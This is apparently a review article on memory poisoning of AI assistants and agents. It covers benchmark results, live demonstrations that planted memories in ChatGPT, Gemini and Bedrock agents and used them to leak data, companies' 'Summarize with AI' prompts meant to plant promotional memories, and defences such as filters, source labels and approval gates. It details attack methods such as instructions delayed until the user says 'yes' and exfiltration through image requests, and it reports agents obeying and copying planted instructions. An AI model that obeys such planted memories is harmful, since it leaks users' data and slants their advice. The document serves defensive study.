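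The table also shows whether the attack affected each task independently. With Letta, it affected 46% of later tasks within one area. If tasks had been affected independently at that rate, about 95% of runs of those lengths would have had at least one affected task, but only about 51% did. In each run, the instruction seems either to have had no effect or to have affected most tasks after it first worked. Memora's runs after the earlier conversations were closer to independence, which would have predicted about 59% rather than the observed 45%.

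Letta's design probably explains the clustering. It keeps a block of core notes that the agent sees in every session without searching for them, so an instruction that gets into the block is always present. In the mixed sequences without earlier conversations, the attack's success rate against Letta stayed at around 15% even more than 30 sessions later, while it declined against the other four systems. When the store already held dozens of conversations, the instruction rarely came up again and no later task went wrong. An attack on a new user's assistant may therefore be more dangerous than the same attack a year later, at least with this kind of memory.

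Agents can also make a planted instruction more effective by copying it when they record their own actions. With Letta, refining the attack text raised the share of affected retrievals that contained both the original and a later copy from 21% to 53%, while the rate at which agents obeyed a retrieved instruction rose from 24% to 64%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the copies may have made the instruction look established. But the refined text may have been more persuasive, and more obedience would also produce more copies.

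*MemoryDojo* covers some of the models released since the May experiments. Besides GPT-5.6 Luna, it tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and no model resisted the attack across all five memory systems. With Letta, agents running GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted instruction in every later task but followed it in only 15%. However, Yang and colleagues had refined the text against Luna, so the test may have been easier for the other models. These results may not hold for the strongest models available now.

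### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The 66% end-to-end rate for Kimi-K2.6 applies only when the assistant has read a hostile document and the user later asks for something related to the planted memory. The experiments set up both conditions, but how often they occur in ordinary use is unknown.

As an invented example, suppose that one user in 10,000 opens such a document in a given month, that half of those users later ask a related question, and that the attack then works 60% of the time. The risk per user is 3 in 100,000. That is very small for one person, but in a service with 100 million users it means 3,000 changed answers from that month's documents, which could well be enough for an attacker who is selling something.

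A measured rate also depends as much on the product as on the model inside it. Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the instructions, memory tool and document format of other companies' assistants. Its writing rate was 97% in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 36% in its own setup to 77% in the ChatGPT-style one. A company could therefore raise or lower its users' risk considerably by changing the software around a model, which would make the published rate out of date.

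The researchers had to reconstruct some of those arrangements from leaked or inferred instructions. To check that their copies were realistic, they tried 25 attacks per product on the real websites. The attacks worked 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini, where a memory sometimes didn't appear in the list despite a message that it had been saved. The results show that the simulation was close to the real products, except perhaps for Gemini. They are not success rates for the live products, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the simulation.

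The attacker's skill also matters. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried 20 wordings of the same request, the writing rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who can test many wordings will eventually find a good one, even if the first fails completely. The experiments used only one hostile document per session, whereas an advertiser could put the same claim on hundreds of pages.

Finally, a changed answer can be minor. The model that judged the chats used a four-point scale, and any score above the lowest counted as use. Across related and unrelated chats, the false memory influenced 21% of GPT-5.4's conversations at least slightly and 16% strongly. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 45.5% and 38%. Most of the influence was therefore substantial, but an unwanted mention of a vacuum cleaner brand is much less serious than a leaked file.

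### When the memory is true

Accurate memories can also spoil answers, even without an attacker. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two ways this happens. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. For example, an assistant that remembers a user struggled at school might oversimplify its answer to their question about a medicine. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model slants a factual answer towards a belief stored in the user's memories. A user who once called index funds a swindle might get a biased comparison of ways to save.

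Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and nearly 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate for both, at 4% and 59%. Leakage was worst from memories about education into questions about health, where 61% of answers failed.

These rates are high partly by design. A search program generated combinations of memories and questions and kept those on which models tended to fail, and human reviewers then checked that they were realistic. Each model answered every question three times and failed it if any answer was bad. Cases selected this way can't be used to estimate how often models fail in general, although Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy cases a fair approximation of ordinary use. The controls are more persuasive. Swapping in memories from other cases cut the leakage rate by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy,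 so the memories caused much of the problem.

The selection also explains an apparent conflict with *Hidden in Memory*, in which false memories hardly ever affected unrelated chats. The unrelated requests in that paper had no connection to the memory, while many *PersistBench* questions have a superficial one, such as a shared theme or phrase, that a sensible person would ignore. A planted memory that shares a theme with many ordinary questions could therefore affect the answers to them.

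Stricter retrieval reduces both kinds of failure, but it also makes models less likely to make full use of memories they need. In one test, the system passed on a memory only if it was sufficiently similar to the question. As the researchers raised the threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, while the rate at which models failed to make full use of a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. An assistant with a filter that strict would stop bringing up the user's schooldays, but it would probably overlook the peanut allergy too. When a separate model chose the memories, leakage fell to 31% and the rate of failure to use needed memories rose only to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) later used the same cases to test whether organising memories, instead of giving the model a plain list,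 would reduce these failures.

Some models look safe on leakage mainly because they make little use of memory. GPT-4o had a leakage rate of 13%, but it failed in 53% of the cases where a memory would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% of those cases and had a leakage rate of 18%, so a model can do well on both. It still sided with the user's recorded beliefs in 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

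## Memory poisoning found outside the laboratory

Public reports of memory poisoning in real products contain three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse: demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm. In a demonstration, a researcher plants a false memory in a product that people use, usually in their own account. In an attempt, someone with something to gain tries to plant one in other people's assistants, such as a company that wants those assistants to recommend it. Confirmed harm means that an identifiable person or organisation lost something, such as money or data, because of a planted memory. Researchers have published many demonstrations and counted dozens of attempts, but confirmed harm is much harder to find.

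### Demonstrations on live products

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the version Rehberger sent a month later, which planted a standing instruction to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server he controlled. ChatGPT sent the text as part of a request for an image that could be invisible. It brought the memory into each new chat, so the leak would continue until the user found and deleted the entry.

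OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September 2024. It had known about the image trick since April 2023 and had partly blocked it in the web version that December, but the Mac and Android apps came out later with the same weakness. The September fix did not stop memories from being planted, and Rehberger warned that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory its author wanted.

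In February 2025 Rehberger showed that Gemini had a similar problem. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the user asks for a summary of a document about Einstein, and Gemini ends up storing that the user is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat. Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while handling outside material. Instructions in the document got round this by delaying the save until the user next typed a word such as "yes". The conditional commands in MPBench later worked the same way. The false facts persisted in later sessions, though Gemini showed a notice when it saved them, with a link to the list of saved memories.

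Google rated the problem low in both likelihood and impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. Rehberger promised to update his post if they did, and the post records no fix. The likelihood rating was defensible for an attack that needed a hostile upload and a further reply from the user, but it looks weaker now that assistants read email and connected files. In their 2026 tests, Pulipaka and colleagues could still plant false memories on the live Gemini site.

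In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, targeted Amazon Bedrock, a platform on which developers build their own agents. Unit 42 used it to build a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. Invisible text on a web page targeted only the summary that Bedrock writes at the end of a session, so the conversation itself looked normal. When the user came back several days later to book another trip, the agent made the booking and quietly sent the details to the attacker's server. Developers can set Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

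Amazon responded that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on protections the platform already offers. Unit 42 agreed that these protections would stop it and that the attack did not reveal a flaw in Bedrock. Unit 42 had left Guardrails, Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, switched off. The test therefore shows what can happen when developers do the same, but not how many do.

Later that month LayerX, a browser security company, reported a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory without a document. The attack uses an old trick called cross-site request forgery. A user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page, which makes the browser send ChatGPT a request that appears to come from the user and adds an instruction to memory. In LayerX's example, the user later asks for code, and ChatGPT adds a line that downloads a program from the attacker's server.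 LayerX acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes warned the user or blocked the attempt.

The planted instruction belongs to the account, so it follows the user between work and home computers and from one browser to another. According to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), it stays until the user deletes it in the settings. LayerX presented the problem as a vulnerability in Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, but it affected ChatGPT users on any browser. Atlas users were at greater risk because Atlas keeps them logged in by default and blocked few malicious pages. In LayerX's test, Atlas let through 94% of malicious pages, about twice as many as Edge (47%), while Chrome let through 53%. LayerX's muddled claim that Atlas users were "up to 90% more" exposed seems to come from comparing the shares that each browser blocked.

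LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and did not publish the technical details, which protects users but makes the finding hard to check. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly. It described general protections in Atlas to Fortune (2025), such as a mode in which ChatGPT acts without the user's login, but that was four days before LayerX published.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) describes an attack that got past a barrier OpenAI had built to stop roughly this kind of attack. ChatGPT hands web browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. Tenable's researchers left an instruction in the comments under a blog post. SearchGPT repeated the instruction in its answer, and ChatGPT followed it because it treated that answer as part of its own conversation. In the version that targeted memory, ChatGPT stored an instruction to leak private information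 in every later reply. The researchers showed this with ChatGPT 4o and confirmed that several of their other findings still applied to ChatGPT 5.

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of these flaws, but its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists the one involving memory as unpatched. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December 2024, after OpenAI had repeatedly directed it to a bug-bounty site that Tenable could not use. It had asked for a status update six times by mid-March 2025, and the timeline shows no reply. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw since.

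By the time the security company Radware published *ZombieAgent* in January 2026, OpenAI had also barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open Gmail afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant two instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to do what it said. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The attacker could presumably issue new orders by sending another email, something Rehberger had said in 2024 was technically possible.

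Radware's demonstration also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report, but Radware doesn't specify in its timeline which of these steps the fix blocked.

The clearest of these fixes, the one for SpAIware, stopped data from being sent out but still let attackers plant memories. This is understandable, because blocking a suspicious image request is a narrower engineering job than deciding which sentences to save as memories, which requires knowing who wrote them. But the fix offers no protection against a planted advertisement, which doesn't need to send data anywhere.

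### Companies that want to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft found companies using memory poisoning to advertise. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

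The companies, one of which sold security products, typically put these prompts in pre-filled links behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* had rated ChatGPT's automatic submission of such text a high-severity flaw, a step above its medium rating for the memory flaw. The prompts Microsoft collected usually combined a request for the promised summary with an extra instruction. A financial blog wanted the assistant to treat it as the place to go for cryptocurrency questions, and a health service wanted to be treated as a lasting source of expertise. In the most aggressive prompts, companies attempted to store an entire sales pitch, including product features.

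Website owners don't need any skill to do this. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made button code, and to plugins that do the same job. Their sellers promise to help a site "build presence in AI memory". AINauten's *AI Summary Widget*, a similar tool, has a preset called "Cite & Remember". According to its website, AI share buttons get 45% more clicks than ordinary social media buttons. A click doesn't show that an assistant remembered anything. Search Engine Land, a search-marketing publication, warned that the average site owner might not match the results of a successful user of AI buttons.

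Many of the people installing these buttons probably see them as a new form of search optimisation, which helps explain why the companies were so ordinary. The harm can still spread beyond the company's own claims. Microsoft points out that many of the sites also have comment sections, and an assistant that has come to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

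The study is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Microsoft reports neither the number of emails nor the number of clicks, so a distinct prompt could have reached ten people or a million. It did publish search queries that some customers can use to find clicks in their own organisations, but a click shows only that an assistant may have saved something. Microsoft demonstrated a successful save with a made-up website, and said that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. The study's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a promoted supplier is hypothetical.

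The count of 31 companies is also a minimum. Microsoft started from links in email, so it would have missed buttons that visitors clicked on a website. The total is therefore a poor basis for judging whether the practice is common.

Later in 2026 Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* described two more companies with live buttons of this kind. Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, found one on the blog of a business that makes software for managing user consent. The other was on a web security company's competitor comparison pages, which invited visitors to "ask AI" for a second opinion. Its prompt told the assistant to rely only on the company's own page and to save the company's domain as a trusted source. Reflectiz distinguishes a flattering ready-made question, which is ordinary marketing that affects one answer, from an instruction to remember the company, which affects later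 answers too.

Reflectiz repeats Microsoft's total and adds no new one. Its examples of biased answers are illustrations and aren't based on measurements. It also describes plugins that track button clicks and compare them with later visits from AI companies' web crawlers. Sellers can show their customers these numbers, but they don't measure memory either.

### Hidden prompts and agent skills

Researchers have found far more cases of prompt injection in general. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added results from two services that scan the internet. They confirmed about 15,400 prompts, hidden or visible, aimed at AI systems. Roughly 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. Many more were defensive, such as those meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content or to detect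 bots. In the main crawl, about eight pages in every million contained a prompt.

The closest match to Microsoft's examples was a text on 540 pages of a single site. It described the page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructed AI systems to trust no other. The count as a whole is weak evidence about memory poisoning, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The button prompts that Microsoft quotes are polite requests for a summary and a lasting note and contain no such phrases, so this search would probably have missed them.

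Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models with the prompts they had found. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when models could see how the page was structured. These tests measured whether a model obeyed while summarising a page, not whether it saved anything. Even so, the prompts people publish seem far cruder than the trained emails in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That is reassuring for now, but attackers could learn better methods from the research.

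Agents are also vulnerable because their users install skills, which are add-ons that strangers write. In *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal described a published OpenClaw skill called "devinism", billed as the first AI religion. Its installer writes reminders into the files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, and those lines may remain and keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill. VirusTotal also found a skill called "wake-up", which has the agent check a set of instructions every four hours, encourages it to recruit other agents, and keeps a count of its "infections".

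Both skills were available to the public, so they count as more than laboratory work, but neither is a clear case of an attack on an unwilling victim. "Devinism" is presented as a benign demonstration of how ideas spread, and the user has to run its installer. VirusTotal thought "wake-up" looked like an art project or a social experiment. The same post covers skills that stole passwords or opened a back door, but those worked through ordinary malicious code and didn't need the agent's memory.

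### Looking for a confirmed victim

One public record appears to report actual thefts, but it shouldn't count as confirmed harm without better evidence. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, states that data thefts had already occurred by the time OpenAI patched the flaw. However, the summary is labelled "AI generated", and Radware, whose researchers discovered ZombieAgent, describes only its own demonstrations.

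Press coverage later in the year still consisted mostly of warnings. TechRadar reported on a threat model from Forcepoint in August, and O'Flaherty (2026) explained the same warning to businesses in November in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* None of these studies and reports establishes that a planted memory harmed a particular person or company. There may be cases that nobody has published or recognised.

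A promotional memory would be especially hard to recognise because its effect looks like ordinary advice. Microsoft notes that people don't always check an assistant's recommendation as carefully as they would an unfamiliar website, and that users who did suspect something wouldn't know how to investigate.

Suppose the assistants of 100 people hold a planted memory praising an accounting service, and they recommend it to 30 of those people. Without the memory, they would have recommended it to 20. The memory changed the advice for ten people, but none of the 30 can tell whether they are among those ten. The service may also be good, in which case even those ten have no obvious loss to report. To find the effect, someone would have to ask the same question many times with and without the memory, preferably before the assistant's developer updated the model.

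Data theft would cause a more definite loss, but it would not necessarily be easier to notice. Unit 42's travel agent still completed the booking as the user had asked. In ZombieAgent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer would probably have detected nothing unusual. VirusTotal similarly says that instructions in an agent's files can work without a suspicious program that keeps running, and that the only sign of trouble may be a change in the agent's behavior.

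Deleting a planted memory can also destroy evidence of how it got there. Microsoft and Rehberger both sensibly advise users to delete memories they don't recognise, but once the entry is gone, it is much harder to connect a bad recommendation with a button the user clicked two months earlier.

The companies that run the assistants are better placed to investigate, because they could search their memory stores for the wording of known promotional prompts and count the accounts that contain it, without waiting for complaints. Microsoft's study counted the links in email but did not search memory stores.

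## Technical defences and what they cost

Suppose a company receives an email saying that one of its suppliers has a new bank account. The agent that handles the company's invoices reads the email and saves the account number. The email may be genuine, because suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief. A defence that discards all such emails would stop the thief but could also leave the real supplier unpaid.

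Developers can intervene before the agent saves the number, while it is stored, when the agent is about to use it, or after somebody discovers the fraud.

### Before the agent saves anything

Filters for prompt injection already exist, and Dash and colleagues tested whether four of them would catch memory poisoning.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Attacks with obvious signs | Attacks without them | Harmless texts flagged |
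|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Some memory-poisoning attacks contain obvious signs, such as an order to remember something. Others have no such signs and plant plausible false facts or invented records of past successes. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injected text, did best of the filters, while DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped only a little, and PromptArmor got slightly worse.

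Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If, hypothetically, 100 in a million documents contained attacks, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real.

Polite wording can be enough to get an attack past a filter such as PromptArmor. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini on the paper's own attack emails. The filter caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

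Some attacks contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded falsehoods, such as the claim that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The filter in Karunanidhi's own memory product had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored memories and cut the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%.

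A developer can instead leave outside text unfiltered and tell the model not to save memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this defence on the attacks they had used to measure how often models store false memories. Plain hardening adds a warning to the system prompt, and optimised hardening uses software to refine the warning against attacks that try to evade it. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text and tells the model to save nothing between them. The last version combines plain hardening with spotlighting. Each cell below gives the share of false memories about the user that the model stored, first for the original attack and then for one adapted to the defence.

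| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Plain hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
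| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek under the adapted attack.)

One added warning appeared to solve the problem on Gemini but did almost nothing for GPT-5.5, so testing on Gemini alone would mislead a developer. Optimised hardening worked very well on Kimi against the original attack, but less well against an adapted one. In several tests the adapted attack did worse than the original, so the search had not found the strongest attack and the true success rates could be higher. Hardening appears to interfere little with normal use, since models with either kind still saved what users directly asked them to save, but that check doesn't show whether they still save useful facts from documents.

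In the same study, the best document scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the hostile passage. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activity also separated poisoned documents from clean ones, after training on as few as 125 documents. Classifiers trained on one model worked fairly well on others, but only with the right method of matching the two models' internal activity. A company that only rents a model usually can't use these classifiers, because it can't see that activity.

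A save policy judges the proposed memory itself. Torres and colleagues built one called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model gives each candidate four scores from 0 to 1: utility (u), trust (r), type (t) and origin (o). Instructions score 1 for type, contact details 0.1 and plain facts 0. A client's email scores 0.5 for origin and an untrusted one 0.2. The software then calculates

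usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability below 0.6.

Suppose the model gives the new bank account number the highest utility and no trust. Its usefulness is then 0.6, which passes. If the number counts as a contact detail from an untrusted email, its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which also passes. If it counts as a plain fact, its vulnerability is zero whoever sent it. The rule would therefore accept the thief's account number, although it would reject a standing instruction from the same sender (vulnerability 0.8), so it makes sense that the middle level still let in most of the attacks.

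The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, rejects anything that looks able to change the agent's behaviour, and asks a second model whether an attack has fooled the first. It cut the average share of planted memories stored from about 98% to 15% on three models. A small Llama model, which handled the long checklist badly, still stored 77%. The strictest level could also block a genuine change of bank details, because that changes what the agent does too.

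A blunter rule is to save nothing from outside sources. GPT-6 Luna nearly did this with no defence in place in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), a test built around payments and company contacts. It saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts it read in documents, so it later lacked some of the details it needed. The assistant can instead ask the user before each save. But the user has to judge each entry without knowing what it will later affect, and an attacker can exploit the reply, as with the instructions that took effect only after the user said "yes".

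No filter can be complete, the usual argument goes, because models don't reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker can keep rewording an order until a model follows it. Karunanidhi's result extends the problem to false information, since even a model that never confused data with instructions could not determine from an email whether the account number in it was correct. But a company doesn't have to recognise every false entry if it limits what an entry can authorise. To set those limits, its software needs a record of where each entry came from.

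### Keeping the source with the entry

Suppose the user told the agent in January that the supplier's account ends in 2093. In March the email gives one ending in 4417.

Without provenance, the agent writes a short note with the new number. The memory system later merges this note with the older one and keeps the new number. In April the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice. The agent finds only the new number, which looks like any other company record, and pays the thief.

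A memory system that records provenance stores the March entry with the email's identifier, the date, an "untrusted" label and an expiry date. It keeps the January entry separate, marked as the user's own statement. When the invoice comes due, the agent can show the user both account numbers and where each came from. The user then rings the supplier on a phone number the company already had. If the change is genuine, the agent records the new account number as the user's own statement, and the user doesn't need to confirm it again.

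In Motwani's version of the rules, a value from the user always outranks one from outside. This stops the thief, but after a genuine change of account, the assistant could send the money to the closed one without asking anyone. Motwani's test doesn't measure this problem because the true facts in it never change.

A source label is also easy to lose. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's summary can drop the hostile wording and the source but keep the harmful instruction. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lists two more ways for untrusted text to gain trust. A trusted tool can repeat an outsider's text, for example if the agent enters the false account in the supplier database and later reads it back as a company record. An attacker can also send the same claim in several emails to make it look confirmed. In Louck's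 design, anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, and repeated outside claims don't count as confirmation.

An assistant's trust in a piece of information has to depend on its source, because anyone can word a false claim confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets trust at the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for the content. Persuasive wording therefore can't raise an email's trust above its sender's score, but a true email from an unknown sender also gets low trust.

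Labelling notes as trusted or untrusted can cause a system to mark the user's own information as untrusted. When Motwani let the system merge the two kinds of note, the merged note was labelled untrusted, so the user's own answer became untrusted and later expired. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate removed the problem.

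Expiry dates limit how long a planted entry can stay in memory, but they also remove true facts that nobody has confirmed. With no attacker present, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had all the details it needed in the undefended system but lacked 2% of them in the protected one, where untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. An agent can also cause harm by dropping an end date that the source gave. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that sets a temporary payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it pays an obsolete account.

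Storing facts apart from instructions helps with a different attack, in which the email tells the agent to copy every invoice to an outside address. A system that never treats a stored note as a command can ignore that instruction. However, the separation doesn't stop a false account number, because the system stores it as a fact. Sonnet 5.5 followed none of the standing instructions Motwani planted, but with no defence it used 86% of the false values planted for details the user had never given.

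### At retrieval

A system with source labels can use them to rank memories. Karunanidhi's product added a bonus to the similarity scores of entries from trusted sources. At the default setting, an untrusted entry outranked a trusted one only if its similarity was more than 0.175 higher. The planted statements gained 0.32 just by resembling the question, so the defence had no detectable effect.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight until an untrusted entry lost 0.245 points, in a system where similarity could contribute at most 0.45. To make up for that loss, an untrusted entry needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 (0.245 ÷ 0.45). Accuracy rose from 32% to 70% on a set where most untrusted content was harmless. But where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every relevant memory, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places untrusted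 entries can take instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built that version.

A model can also check each entry when it is retrieved. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen drops entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Combined with the strictest save policy, the screen reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% on every model except Llama, where it was 20%. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour.

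In the results for one memory system, the defence lowered answer quality by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents still mostly chose the right tools. Torres and colleagues tested this on a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details, a fairer test than one where nothing changes. But they picked the scoring weights by intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence, so the attacks' low success rates are encouraging but may not last.

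Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of four simple defences in conversations with no attacks. A retrieval filter that had a model judge whether each memory looked trustworthy used 3% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because each question draws on several memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Reviewers found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled drops. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant, and three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

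Overall accuracy didn't detectably change, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the lost memories. Bhowmik suggests showing the filter the question and the memory's original context, which would use more tokens. The provenance check in the same study had no drawback, but only because all the text counted as coming from the user, so it never had anything to block.

### Approval before an action

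The strongest results come from rules applied just before the agent takes a consequential action, such as paying money or sending data. Motwani tested six models in 60 simulated sessions of office work, in which outside documents contained both planted and genuine details. One version of the defence showed the model source labels and let it decide what to do. In the other, the surrounding software also prevented untrusted memories from starting an action and required the user to approve any untrusted value before the agent used it.

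In the table, "wrong action" means the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. "Done without asking" means the share of requests made with no attacker present that the agent completed correctly without involving the user. Each cell gives the figures for no defence, labels only and enforced rules, in that order.

| Model | Wrong action | Done without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
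| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Labels were nearly enough for four models, but Llama acted on untrusted memories despite the labels in 347 of the 349 cases where it had nothing trusted to use instead. A company's next model may not follow labels even if its current one does, which is a good reason to enforce the rules in software.

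All six models end at 86% because of how Motwani built the test. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer, and 15 genuine details came only from outside. The enforced rules required one exchange with the user for each of those details, which is about 14% of 105 and leaves 86%. After that exchange, the answer counted as the user's own. A company that pays the same suppliers every month would therefore get most of the interruptions early on, while one that deals with new suppliers every day would keep getting them.

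The remaining 5% on Llama came from the simulated user approving bad requests, which it did one time in ten. When Motwani raised that to half the time, Llama's rate rose to 15%. The simulated user was otherwise ideal and always gave the right value immediately. A real bookkeeper might check the new account number against the same email it came from, or stop reading the prompts after the first twenty.

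Louck's design narrows each approval to one payment of one amount to one account, so an attacker can't swap the account number after the user agrees. The agent can use each approval only once. It can go ahead without the user if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm the value.

Louck reports no successful attacks on eight models and no loss of legitimate work. The second result doesn't contradict Motwani's 14%, because Louck counts a task as successful even if the user had to approve it. Louck also used software to check all 3,270 possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which an untrusted entry triggered an action without confirmation. This guarantee depends on correct source labels. If a thief takes over the supplier register itself, the false number arrives with a trusted label, though Louck's rule of two independent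 sources limits the damage when an untrusted memory also needs confirmation.

These limits on authority contain the damage from theft and data leaks much better than the damage from bad advice. Louck's design lets untrusted memories influence ordinary answers, with their source shown, and some biased answers are an accepted result. If a web page plants the false entry about the peanut allergy, the assistant can still suggest satay, because doing so doesn't involve paying anyone or sending anything. It can likewise repeat a planted recommendation for an accounting service.

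### Cleaning up afterwards

Suppose the company discovers in May that the March email was fraudulent. It needs to remove the account number from every note, summary and saved procedure, and keep everything else it knows about the supplier.

Source records make planted memories much easier to remove. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the models had saved remained, because the agents' notes didn't record where they came from. None remained when the notes had labels. But Motwani didn't count how many true memories were also deleted. The labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact saved in the same session as a planted item would have been deleted too.

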